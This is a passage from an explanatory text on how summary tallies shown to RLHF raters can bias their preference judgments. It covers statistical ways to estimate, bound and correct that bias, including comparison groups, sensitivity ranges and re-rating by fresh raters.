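Most existing datasets offer no such comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. The datasets usually don't record what a rater had seen before, and often don't record how the platform assigned her tasks. An analyst who suspects that summaries influenced the answers has to reconstruct which raters could have seen which summaries.

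If the analyst can date a disclosure, for example from the release of a model or the day a platform introduced agreement scores, she can compare answers before and after it. She also needs a comparison group of raters who couldn't have seen the summary, such as those working for another contractor. Suppose the share choosing long replies rises from 70% to 76% among raters who could have seen the summary and from 70% to 72% among those who couldn't. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, the difference between the two increases. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the summary, which is more plausible if they had moved together for several earlier batches. If she can identify individual raters, she can also follow the same people through both periods to rule out a change in the workforce as the cause.

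Without dates or a comparison group, an analyst can still calculate how large an effect would overturn a conclusion. Suppose 62% of all answers favor long replies, at most half of the answers came after a summary, and the summary changed the share among those by at most 10 points. Without any summary, the share would then be between 57% and 67%, so most answers would still favor long replies. If only 53% had favored long replies, the range would be 48% to 58%, and most answers could have favored short ones. The 10-point limit is an assumption, so the analyst should report how the conclusion changes with other values.

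Ordinary quality checks won't reveal the bias caused by showing raters a tally. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checks based on agreement can't remove a bias that raters share, and a tally that moves everyone the same way makes them agree more. They add that correlated answers amount to fewer independent observations, so an analyst who treats every answer as independent will be too confident. Allowing for correlation within batches makes the margin of error more realistic, but it doesn't remove the tally's effect on the estimate.

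The most direct remedy is to have raters who have seen no summary judge a small random sample of the old pairs. If their answers match the old ones to within a few points, the summaries probably did little damage. If they don't, the developer still has to rule out other causes, since the new raters may differ from the old ones and tastes may have changed. Recruiting from the same pool reduces differences between the raters. Including some pairs that the original raters judged before any disclosure helps with both problems, because the old and new answers on those pairs should differ only for reasons unrelated to the summaries.
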